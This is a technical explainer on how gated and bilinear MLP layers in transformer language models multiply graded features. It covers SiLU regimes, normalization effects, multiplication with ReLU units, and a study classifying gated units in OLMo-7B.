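# Multiplicative feature interactions in gated and bilinear transformer MLP layers

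## What are gated and bilinear layers, and what is a graded feature?

A gated layer is a part of a neural network that computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer omits the nonlinear function. Most current large language models contain gated layers. *Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) shows that in the Qwen3 family, these layers account for most of the parameters and most of the arithmetic in each block. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network's behavior by the computations inside it. The multiplication interests researchers in this field because a product of two sums can be expanded algebraically, unlike the functions that older layers used.

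### The residual stream and its features

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes both kinds of layer as reading from the stream by a linear projection and writing to it by addition. Each reading is a dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the stream and a weight vector. A layer can only add to the stream, but adding the negative of something already there has nearly the same effect as erasing it. A normalization step rescales the stream before the MLP layer reads it, and x denotes the rescaled vector.

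A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a verb probably comes next." This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third but warns against settling on it too early. The paper takes a firmer position on how a network stores features. In its account, each feature has a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector at a given token is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a number that gives the feature's strength.

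Suppose a stream has two dimensions, where the direction a = (1, 0) stands for "French" and b = (0, 1) for "legal document." A token with vector x = 2a + 0.5b = (2, 0.5) then has French at strength 2 and legal document at strength 0.5. The dot product of x with a gives the French strength, 2.

A graded feature is one whose strength carries information, such as how confident the model is that the text is French, or how negative a review sounds. If a feature only marks whether French is present, a strength of 2 means the same as a strength of 1. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread lists two properties that make a representation linear in the mathematical sense. Features must combine by addition, and a feature's intensity must appear as scaling, so that more of the property means a longer vector in the same direction. The second property lets strength carry information, but it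 may not hold for every feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a transformer, trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, that represents its next-token probabilities as a fractal in several dimensions. A single number could not express the strength of such a feature.

In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose the example has a third feature, "formal tone," with direction c = (0.6, 0.8). The token x = (2, 0.5) contains no formal tone, yet its reading along c is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. This false reading is called interference. The example exaggerates it, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, and their number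 grows exponentially with the dimension.

Whether superposition helps a network depends on how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, meaning usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature includes about 0.31 times the strength of each neighbor and about −0.81 times the strength of each of the two features farther away. The networks ended in a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls this step essential to the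 arrangement because it suppresses small interference. But such a cutoff is a problem for graded features, because it removes weak true readings along with weak false ones.

Interference also varies between features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are dense or important, or that need low error, tend to get directions with less interference, and a network packs the rare and unimportant ones together more tightly.

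Researchers cannot observe these directions directly, so they estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The coefficients estimate the features' strengths. For x = (2, 0.5) and a dictionary of a, b and c, the coefficients would ideally be 2, 0.5 and 0. But 1.625a + 0.625c is the same vector and also uses only two features, so favoring sums with few terms does not settle which answer is right. Elhage and colleagues note that a vector can have several such reconstructions when more features are present at once than the arrangement allows for. The problem should be milder in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions and much less overlap. Still, an SAE's estimate of a feature's strength depends on what else is in the dictionary.

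### From the standard layer to the bilinear one

An MLP layer consists of many hidden units, often several thousand. In the older design each unit has two weight vectors. It takes one reading of the stream, passes the result through an elementwise activation (a function that acts on each unit separately), and adds the outcome to the stream along an output direction. With g for the vector that does the reading, p for the output weight and φ for the activation, a standard unit adds

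φ(g · x) p

to the stream, and the layer's output is the sum over all its units. Three activations matter here. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. GELU(z) is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU(z), also known as Swish, is z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

A gated unit has a third weight vector, v, and adds

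φ(g · x) (v · x) p.

The three weights are the gate weight g, whose reading g · x goes through the activation φ; the linear weight v, whose reading does not; and the output weight p. Engineers call these the gate, up and down projections. The layers in this family differ only in φ. The last two columns of the table give the value of φ when the gate reading is 2 and when it is −0.5. We omit bias terms, which many current models don't use.

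| Layer | What one unit adds | φ at 2 | φ at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP with ReLU | ReLU(g · x) p | 2 | 0 |
| GLU | σ(g · x) (v · x) p | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g · x) (v · x) p | 2 | 0 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g · x) (v · x) p | 1.95 | −0.15 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g · x) (v · x) p | 1.76 | −0.19 |
| Bilinear | (g · x) (v · x) p | 2 | −0.5 |

Unlike the standard unit, the others have a second reading, v · x, so their output can take either sign. A ReLU unit can only add its output direction to the stream. When its gate is open, a gated unit adds its output direction if v · x is positive and subtracts it if v · x is negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

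In the original GLU (gated linear unit), the gate factor always lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can only scale the linear reading down. With ReLU, GELU or SiLU in place of the sigmoid, the factor has no upper limit, and doubling a positive gate reading roughly doubles the output. A gate is closed when its reading is zero or negative. A closed ReGLU gate sets the unit's output to zero, while a closed GeGLU or SwiGLU gate can still multiply the linear reading by a small negative factor, which for SiLU never goes below about −0.28. The bilinear unit has no gate in the usual sense, because its two readings, g and v, can be swapped without changing the output, and two negative readings give a positive product.

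SwiGLU and the bilinear layer are closer relatives than the table suggests. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found Swish by an automated search over formulas built from simple parts, and they defined it with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = z σ(βz).

A gated unit with this activation therefore adds

σ(β g · x) × (g · x) (v · x) p,

which is a bilinear unit multiplied by a sigmoid. At β = 0 the sigmoid is the constant σ(0) = 1/2, Swish becomes the straight line z/2, and the unit is exactly half a bilinear unit, a factor that the output weight can absorb. At β = 1 the activation is SiLU and the unit is a SwiGLU unit. As β grows without limit the sigmoid turns into a switch between 0 and 1, and the unit approaches ReGLU. For a gate reading of −2, the activation goes from −1 at β = 0 to −0.24 at β = 1 and on towards 0. GELU fits in as well, since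 Ramachandran and colleagues liken its shape to that of Swish with β = 1.4. When they let an image network learn its own values of β, these spread out between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1. SwiGLU language models normally fix β at 1, so the parameter mostly helps to relate the layers to one another on paper.

### Where the layers came from and who uses them

Later papers trace the bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton's *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (2007), but the connection is loose. Their log-bilinear model predicts a vector for the next word as a linear function of the preceding words' vectors, then scores every word in the vocabulary by the dot product of its vector with the prediction. The score is bilinear because it is linear in both the context vectors and the candidate word's vector. These are different inputs, whereas a bilinear layer multiplies two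 linear functions of the same vector.

In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the GLU. They took the idea of a gate from recurrent networks and applied it to convolutional language models, which look at a fixed window of preceding words. They argued that the GLU is easier to train than an existing design that multiplied a sigmoid by a tanh (another S-shaped curve). Both of those factors shrink the gradient, the signal by which a network learns, as it passes back through many layers. The GLU leaves one of its two readings linear, so the gradient has a path on which no such curve shrinks it. For comparison, they also removed the sigmoid and called the result a bilinear layer, crediting Mnih and Hinton. It performed better than a purely linear layer but worse than the GLU. They also pointed out that a ReLU is already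 a kind of gate, since ReLU(z) is z multiplied by 1 or 0 according to the sign of z, whereas the GLU lets one reading gate another.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, moved the idea into the transformer's MLP layer and defined ReGLU, GeGLU and SwiGLU. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the standard two, so he cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The gated versions generally did better. He offered no explanation: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still describe the reasons as unclear, but propose as a partial answer that gating speeds up training. Their proof covers two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which training becomes simple enough to analyze. In their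 experiments, which included vision transformers and GPT-2, gating had little effect on the gap between training loss and evaluation loss. None of this work was meant to make networks easier to understand.

The lack of an explanation did not slow adoption. Liu and colleagues write that gated layers have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers in language models and that SwiGLU is the most common variant, citing Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Gerstner and Schütze studied twelve models from six families: Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi use SwiGLU, and Gemma 2 uses GeGLU. All of these models have published weights, so outsiders can examine them. None uses bilinear layers, so researchers have trained their own bilinear networks to study.

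### The question

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE shows which features are present before and after a layer, but not how the layer's weights produce the later features from the earlier ones. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the related argument that looking for feature vectors is an incomplete approach without an account of how networks combine them.

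Suppose the French feature arrives at a layer with strength s and the legal feature with strength t, so that x = sa + tb. A standard unit computes s(g · a) + t(g · b), then applies its activation function to that sum. With ReLU, raising t may change nothing or may switch the unit on, depending on s and whatever else is in the stream. Pearce and colleagues note in *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), a shorter companion paper, that one has to run a ReLU on an input to learn what it will output. In a bilinear layer, each pair of features has a fixed coefficient, which one can compute from the weights before seeing any text. SwiGLU, which most of the models above use, contains the same product multiplied by a sigmoid, whose value depends on everything the gate weight picks up.

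## How does one unit multiply two graded features?

The bilinear unit is the easiest place to start, because it contains nothing but the product. Suppose a token's vector holds two features whose directions f₁ and f₂ have length 1, with strengths a and b, so that x = a f₁ + b f₂. (The letters a and b now stand for numbers; in the French and legal example they were directions.) The gate weight g picks up each feature according to its overlap with that feature's direction. Call these overlaps g₁ = g · f₁ and g₂ = g · f₂, and define v₁ and v₂ in the same way for the linear weight. The two readings are then g₁a + g₂b and v₁a + v₂b, and multiplying them out gives

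(g₁a + g₂b)(v₁a + v₂b) = g₁v₁ a² + (g₁v₂ + g₂v₁) ab + g₂v₂ b².

These are the fixed coefficients mentioned earlier, and only a and b change from token to token.

### Products, squares and mixtures

If g responds only to the first feature and v only to the second, the a² and b² terms vanish and the unit outputs only the product g₁v₂ ab, which is zero whenever either feature is absent.

If both weight vectors pick up only the first feature, the unit computes a square, g₁v₁ a², and a strength of −2 has the same effect as a strength of 2. Pearce and colleagues call the behavior of such squares XOR-like, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. An input that matches only the positive or only the negative entries of the weight vector gives a large output, but an input that matches both gives a small one because the two contributions cancel before squaring.

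Most other weights give a mixture of the product ab and the squares a² and b². Suppose g points along f₁ and v along f₂, but the two directions overlap slightly, with f₁ · f₂ = 0.1. The unit then computes 0.1a² + 1.01ab + 0.1b². At a = 3 and b = 0 the output is 0.9, although the second feature is absent. A later section compares how this interference affects products and thresholds. The ab term can also cancel completely. If g = f₁ + f₂, v = f₁ − f₂, and the features are at right angles, the output is a² − b². So even when both weight vectors respond to both features, the output may not contain their product.

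A unit that responds to ten features has ten squares and 45 products in its expansion, and only 20 overlaps determine all 55 coefficients. A single unit therefore cannot compute an arbitrary set of products. For four features with strengths a, b, c and d, the closest it can get to ab + cd is something like (a + c)(b + d), which also contains ad and cb. Other units in the layer have to cancel these unwanted terms, so the methods in later sections analyze the sum over all units.

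### Five pairs of strengths

The table compares three units that might combine two features, a and b. A bilinear unit computes ab, a SwiGLU unit with a on its gate computes SiLU(a) × b, and a ReLU unit with a threshold computes ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a, b | Bilinear | SwiGLU | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 3.52 | 3 |
| 0.5, 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
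| −1, −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The bilinear unit gives the same output for (−1, −1) as for (1, 1), so nothing later in the network can use this output alone to distinguish two strongly present features from two strongly negative ones. How much this matters depends on whether strengths go below zero. The coefficients of an SAE with a ReLU never do, but a feature such as sentiment could have a positive and a negative end, and interference can push a reading below zero even when the feature's strength is not negative. The SwiGLU unit distinguishes the two cases, though imperfectly. Reversing the sign of both readings multiplies its output by e^−z, where z is the original gate reading. Going from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) therefore multiplies the output by 0.37, reducing it from 0.73 to 0.27. At z = 3 the factor is 0.05.

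Doubling both strengths, from (1, 1) to (2, 2), quadruples the product. The SwiGLU output grows by a factor of 4.8 because the sigmoid factor also increases. The ReLU output triples because of the threshold. Without the threshold, ReLU(a + b) would exactly double, and ReLU(a + b − 1) comes close to doubling once the strengths are large. The product and the ReLU unit also lose different information. The product is the same for (0.5, 2) and (1, 1), while the ReLU output depends only on the sum of the strengths. With a = 3 and b = 0, the ReLU unit outputs 2 and the product is 0, so a strong first feature can make up for a missing second one only in the ReLU unit.

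Unlike the bilinear unit's output, the SwiGLU unit's output also depends on which feature is on the gate. For feature values of 0.5 and 2, it is 0.62 with the first feature on the gate and 0.88 with the second.

Multiplication differs from a logical AND only when feature strengths are graded. If the strengths are only 0 or 1, the bilinear unit and the ReLU unit give the same output for all four combinations, and both compute AND. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) extends this to any number of such inputs. For example, the product of three bits is 1 exactly when their sum is 3, so a single unit with a steep sigmoid can compute the product from the sum.

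### The three regimes of SiLU

How close a SwiGLU unit comes to a product depends on its gate reading, z = g · x.

For large positive z, the sigmoid is close to 1 and SiLU(z) is close to z, so the unit behaves almost like a bilinear one. SiLU(1) is 27 percent below 1, SiLU(2) is 12 percent below 2, and SiLU(4) is 2 percent below 4. The absolute shortfall never exceeds 0.278. If both readings equal z, the output approaches z². *PowLU* (2026) identifies this growth as a source of outliers in training, which can exceed the range of low-precision number formats, and proposes an activation that produces fewer of them.

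Near zero, the sigmoid is approximately 1/2 + z/4, so

SiLU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/4.

At z = 0.5, this approximation gives 0.3125, and the true value is 0.3112. When feature a feeds the gate and feature b feeds the linear side, the unit computes roughly ab/2 + a²b/4. The first term is half of what a bilinear unit computes. The second is third-order, so it shrinks faster than the first as the features get weaker.

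As z decreases from zero, SiLU falls to its minimum of about −0.278 at z ≈ −1.28 and then rises back towards zero. Gate readings of −0.5 and −2.5 both multiply the linear reading by about −0.19, so in this range you can't tell from the output how negative the gate reading was.

An exact formula connects these regimes. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, a paper on recovering a layer's hidden weights from its outputs, use the identity

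SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2).

When x changes sign, both readings change sign, so the z/2 term's contribution to the unit's output stays the same and the tanh term's contribution reverses. Averaging a SwiGLU layer's outputs at x and −x therefore gives exactly half the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. In the table, for example, 0.73 and 0.27 average to 0.5, half of the bilinear unit's 1. The tanh term still matters, because there is no reason to expect a model processing text to receive −x whenever it receives x. At a gate reading of 2, the tanh term contributes 0.76 and the z/2 term contributes 1.

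Llama 2 7B provides an example of the first regime. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied tokens on which a few entries of the residual stream become orders of magnitude larger than usual. One or two MLP layers early in a model typically create these extreme values, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel them. Using 1,024 sentences of web text, they compared the vector of gate readings in these layers before and after SiLU, and found that its direction and length hardly changed on the affected tokens. On those tokens, the layer therefore acts like a bilinear one. The hidden units that produce the extreme values have large output weights, and their gate and linear weights are nearly parallel, so they compute squares. The result covers only a few tokens in a few layers. A vector's length and direction also depend mostly on its largest entries,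 so the comparison is weak evidence about the many gates with small readings.

The next section covers how often gates are in each regime, but counting readings alone can mislead. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) reports that in two small SwiGLU models, only 3 to 5 percent of gate readings exceeded 0.88, yet these accounted for about half of the summed squares of the units' products.

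### Products from units that do not multiply

ReLU and GELU layers can multiply too, but they need several units. The usual construction relies on an identity that turns one product into two squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4.

A standard unit can read a + b or a − b, and ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so any activation that can be used to build a square can also be used to build a product. The squared ReLU is the simplest. Two such units, one reading z and the other −z, add up to exactly z², and *Simultaneous Neural Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2021) uses four to obtain the exact product.

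GELU contains a square only approximately. Near zero,

GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/√(2π) ≈ 0.5z + 0.4z².

A single GELU unit that reads a + b therefore already has a product term of about 0.8ab in its output, mixed with a², b² and the linear terms. Lin and colleagues show how to isolate the product with four units, for any smooth activation that is curved at zero (a bias can shift the input to a curved part if it is not). For GELU their formula is

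[GELU(a + b) + GELU(−a − b) − GELU(a − b) − GELU(b − a)] / 3.19,

where 3.19 is four times the second derivative of GELU at zero. The linear terms cancel within each pair of opposite readings, and the subtraction removes a² and b². For (0.1, 0.1) the result is within 1 percent of the true product. For (1, 1) it is 0.60 instead of 1, and for (2, 2) it is 1.25 instead of 4, because GELU is almost straight that far from zero.

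Shrinking the input and enlarging the output to compensate reduces the error. Dividing the input weights by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 100 brings the results for (1, 1) and (2, 2) to 0.99 and 3.90. Lin and colleagues note that the approximation becomes exact as the input weights shrink toward zero, but that gradient descent cannot reach the arbitrarily large output weights this requires. The larger output weights also multiply any error in the hidden units by 100.

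This construction fails for ReLU because ReLU consists of two straight lines and has no curvature. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the four-unit formula, and using a divisor of 2, gives the smaller of the two strengths in absolute value, with the sign of their product. For the pairs in the table, the results are 1, 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. Like a product, this function is zero when either feature is absent and has the same value for two negative strengths as for two positive ones of the same sizes. But doubling both strengths only doubles its value, whereas it would quadruple a product.

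To get closer to a true product, a ReLU layer has to approximate the curve z² with straight segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) does this with eight ReLU units, whose sum equals z² at eight evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 and is off by at most 1/49 between them. Subtracting this approximation at z = (a − b)/2 from the one at z = (a + b)/2 gives the product of two feature strengths a and b to within about 0.02, as long as both are between −1 and 1. The approximation gets worse outside that range. If the last segment continues in a straight line, the result for a = b = 2 is about 2.7 instead of 4.

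With a single hidden layer, halving the spacing between the points takes about twice as many units and cuts the error to a quarter. Deeper ReLU networks need far fewer units. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), their size has to grow only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. A transformer's MLP layer has only one hidden layer, so the transformer would have to spread the calculation over several blocks to benefit from depth.

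Gated layers can multiply two features exactly by using a pair of units. Suppose one SwiGLU unit has weights g and v, a second has −g and −v, and both have the same output weight. Since SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, their combined output equals that of one bilinear unit. The same cancellation works for GELU and ReLU gates. The (1, 1) and (−1, −1) rows of the table show it for SwiGLU, where 0.73 and 0.27 add up to 1.

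| Kind of unit | Units for one product ab | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1 | exact |
| SwiGLU, GeGLU or ReGLU | 2 | exact |
| Squared ReLU | 4 | exact |
| GELU or SiLU without a gate | 4 | close for small inputs |
| ReLU | 16 | within about 0.02 for strengths from −1 to 1 |

These counts are for particular constructions. Training might produce others, or a rougher approximation that serves the task just as well. The counts do show that every layer in the table can multiply. But in a ReLU or GELU layer the product is spread over several units, and an interpreter who examines any one of them alone will see something other than multiplication.

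### What normalization does to strengths

So far a and b have been strengths in x, the rescaled vector, and not in the residual stream itself. In most current models the rescaling step is RMSNorm. For a stream vector h with d entries and length ‖h‖, Sun and colleagues write it as

x = √d · h / ‖h‖,

leaving out a learned scale for each entry, which the layer's weights can absorb. Every vector leaves this step with length √d. If the stream contains the two features at strengths A and B, at right angles, and everything else in it has length R, then

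ab = d · AB / (A² + B² + R²).

The layer thus multiplies relative strengths, so doubling the entire stream leaves the product unchanged. Doubling only A and B nearly quadruples the product if the two features make up a small part of the stream, and raises it less if they make up a large part. With d = 100, A = B = 1 and R² = 98, the product rises from 1 to 3.8. With R² = 2, it rises from 25 to 40, a factor of 1.6.

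Under this formula, an unrelated feature can also weaken a product. If R² grows from 98 to 398 while A and B stay at 1, the stream becomes twice as long and the product drops from 1 to 0.25, whereas a single reading would only halve. The effect is especially severe with the extreme entries that Sun and colleagues describe. If they make the stream 100 times longer, the product of any two other features shrinks by a factor of 10,000.

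Normalization also caps feature strengths. A weight vector of length 1 has a reading of at most √d, reached only when the whole stream points in its direction. In Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, the maximum is 64, while a typical reading along a random direction is about 1. Squaring raises that ratio to 4,096 to 1, which helps explain how a squaring unit can produce a very large output on a few well-aligned tokens and almost nothing on the rest.

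ReLU and GELU layers receive the same normalized vector, so the threshold in ReLU(a + b − 1) also applies to relative strengths. An SAE trained on the stream before normalization estimates A and B, and predicting a product from them also requires the length of the stream at that token. Relative size matters less for a bias-free ReLU layer than for a product, because the layer's output scales in proportion to its input, while a product scales with the square.

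### Multiplication in trained networks

One well-studied trained network uses an ordinary ReLU layer to combine graded quantities by something close to multiplication. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The model had 512 hidden units and no normalization, so feature strengths reached the MLP layer without being rescaled. It trained on 30 percent of all pairs of numbers and eventually answered almost all of the others correctly.

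The network represents each number m as an angle, by the values cos(wm) and sin(wm), for a handful of frequencies w. These are graded features with strengths between −1 and 1. To find the angle of the sum m + n, the network needs quantities such as

cos(w(m + n)) = cos(wm) cos(wn) − sin(wm) sin(wn),

which is a difference of two products. Here a product's indifference to a double change of sign is exactly what the task requires.

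Nanda and colleagues looked for these products in the hidden units' outputs. Along one direction, they found 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines. The two coefficients are nearly equal in size, as the identity requires. For 433 of the 512 units, a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Replacing those units with their polynomials raised the loss by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. When they kept only the parts proportional to cos(w(m + n)) and sin(w(m + n)), the loss fell by 77 percent, so the other parts were evidently hurting the network's performance.

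The ReLU layer does not deserve all the credit, since two of the four attention heads also compute approximate degree-2 polynomials. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) offers a different account of the MLP layer, which its authors confirmed on another 150 transformers. In that account the network first averages the representations of the two numbers. The average of cos(wm) and cos(wn) equals

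cos(w(m + n)/2) × cos(w(m − n)/2),

so the angle of the sum is already present at half the required frequency. The MLP layer then doubles the frequency, by adding up many ReLU units whose waves are shifted against each other, much as one approximates an integral by a sum. Squaring a cosine would also double its frequency, but ReLU units without biases can do it without squaring, and their output then grows in proportion to the input rather than with its square. Modular addition cannot easily distinguish the two, because the cosine and sine of each number always lie on a circle of fixed size. The experiments are good evidence that a ReLU layer can produce the products this task needs, and much weaker evidence that it would multiply two strengths that vary freely.

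*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared bilinear and ReLU layers on tasks whose answers are products. In one task, the input had three parts and the target was the sum of two interactions, one between the first and second parts and one between the second and third. Each active hidden unit in the bilinear network specialized in one of the two interactions, while most units in a ReLU network with the same number of parameters responded to all three parts. Pruning could remove almost all of the first interaction from the bilinear network and keep over 90 percent of its accuracy on the second, whereas in the ReLU network the two declined together.

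SwiGLU and GeGLU shared some of the advantage in another test, in which networks predicted a rotating object's next orientation from its current orientation and angular velocity. The underlying equation multiplies these two inputs. The orientation is a vector that should always have length 1. When the researchers fed each prediction back in as the next input, the bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU networks stayed close to that length for 200 steps, while the networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units were less stable. Nema and colleagues chose these tasks for their algebraic structure and caution that the results do not directly carry over to open-ended domains. Those domains presumably include language modeling, where nobody knows in advance which features a model should multiply.

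## What do the gates of trained language models do?

A SwiGLU unit's output can be close to the product of its gate and linear readings, to half that product, or to a small negative multiple of the linear reading, depending on the gate reading. Which of these matters in a trained model is an empirical question. The gate might work as a switch, passing the linear reading v · x or blocking it, with no information in how far it opens. The unit multiplies two graded features only if the gate works as a factor, so that a gate reading of 4 has about twice the effect of a reading of 2 and the model's predictions depend on the difference.

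In both cases, the output is exactly proportional to the linear reading when the gate reading is fixed. The evidence therefore has to concern the gate, because the linear reading alone can change the strength or sign of a unit's output.

### Six classes of unit

Gerstner and Schütze started by computing the cosines between the gate weight g, linear weight v and output weight p of every unit in their twelve models. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. When the gate is open, a unit adds more of the component it read along v if v and p point the same way, and removes some of it if they are opposite.

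Reversing the signs of both v and p leaves the unit's behavior unchanged, so the sign of cos(v, p) matters but the sign of cos(g, p) alone does not. Gerstner and Schütze treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeded 0.5, a cutoff they call relatively permissive. This gives six classes, and the last column shows each one's share of the 352,256 units in OLMo-7B.

| Class | cos(v, p) | Size of cos(g, p) | Share in OLMo-7B |
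|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

They also examined one OLMo-7B unit from each class. To interpret a weight vector, they compared it with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. They then found the passages in a 20-million-token sample where the unit's output was largest.

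The enrichment unit's three weight vectors all lie near the direction for *review*. When *review* is already a likely next token, the unit's two input projections are both positive, and the unit makes *review* even more likely. Its largest output came at the line break between an e-book's description and the heading "Reviews."

The conditional enrichment unit does much the same for *well*, and its output peaked on "Oh" in a text that continued ", well." The class is named for an idealized case in which the gate weight g represents something different from v and p. Suppose that v and p represent *review* and g represents "a verb comes next." The unit then strengthens *review* only when a verb is likely, and if the linear reading is negative, it weakens *review* further.

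The conditional depletion unit promotes *these*. Its linear weight points away from *these*, and its gate weight points towards *today* and *nowadays*. It therefore adds *these* when the text is about the present but *these* is not yet a likely next word. One example is a sentence about how quickly social media tools change, where "these days" would fit. The orthogonal output unit promotes *there* when *here* and related words are present, most strongly after "here or." The depletion unit, which concerns *again*, and the proportional change unit, which concerns *when*, are described below.

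All six units are in the last four layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them because their output weights point clearly at a few tokens. They concede that this could be called cherry-picking. The classes also aren't sharply separated. The *these* unit, for example, has a cos(g, p) of −0.4992, less than a thousandth from the cutoff for unconditional depletion.

The three cosines describe which directions a unit reads and writes. They would be the same if every gate were a pure switch, so the classification cannot be used to tell whether a gate acts as a switch or a factor. It does help check whether the two readings differ, which a product of two features requires. In all twelve models, g and v are nearly orthogonal in most units. Among the OLMo-7B units outside the orthogonal output class, only 0.7 percent have |cos(g, v)| above 0.5, so units that square a single direction are rare there.

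### Double checking

A neuron's gate weight and linear weight can point in different directions and still represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze found this in several of their examples and called it double checking. It is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be fairly close to a third. For example, if g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), a concept in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

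They suggest that this makes detection more precise. If g and v are the same vector, both readings are positive for half of all possible inputs. If they are at right angles, both are positive for only a quarter. Suppose the concept is present at strength 2, so that x = (1.41, 1.41). A bilinear unit with these weights outputs 2. An unrelated feature at strength 2 in the direction (1, 0) gives readings of 2 and 0, so the output is 0. If both weights pointed along the concept instead, the outputs would be 4 for the concept and 2 for the unrelated feature, which would still produce half as much output as the concept.

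By the earlier identity, the product a double-checking unit computes is proportional to the square of its two readings' sum minus the square of their difference. The first square measures the squared strength of one feature, and the second acts as a penalty when the readings disagree. An interpreter who inferred from the unit's two nearly perpendicular weight vectors that it multiplies two different features would be wrong.

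Nobody knows how common double-checking is. Gerstner and Schütze propose that its usefulness may explain why so many units have nearly perpendicular g and v. But two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so nearly perpendicular weights need no special explanation. Two of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, the *well* and *these* units, are also not very close to perpendicular. Their cos(g, v) values are 0.48 and 0.50, or angles of about 60 degrees, at which both readings are positive for a third of all inputs. The *there* unit, with a cosine of −0.03, is a better example.

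The argument from halves and quarters depends only on the signs of the readings. A switch on the gate side would narrow the region just as well, so double checking is consistent with both accounts.

### Proportional change

In a proportional change unit, the output weight lies along the gate weight, and the linear weight represents something else. In Gerstner and Schütze's idealized example, the gate and output weights represent *review* and the linear weight represents "a verb comes next". When *review* is present, the unit adds a multiple of *review* proportional to the linear reading, which is negative if a verb is unlikely. Of the classes, this one seems closest to one feature scaling another.

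Their real example is a unit in layer 30 whose output weight points away from *when*, so it promotes *when* if its two readings have opposite signs. The gate opens if *when* is absent from the stream, and the linear reading is negative if tokens such as *timing* and *dates* are likely. The unit therefore promotes *when* in contexts where a time word is likely but *when* is not yet favored. Its largest effect was on the word "at" in "puts you on multiple webpages at," which the original text continued with "as soon as." They suspect this was a machine paraphrase of "at once." The two readings are not independent, since *when* is among the tokens that the linear weight favors, and cos(g, v) is −0.45.

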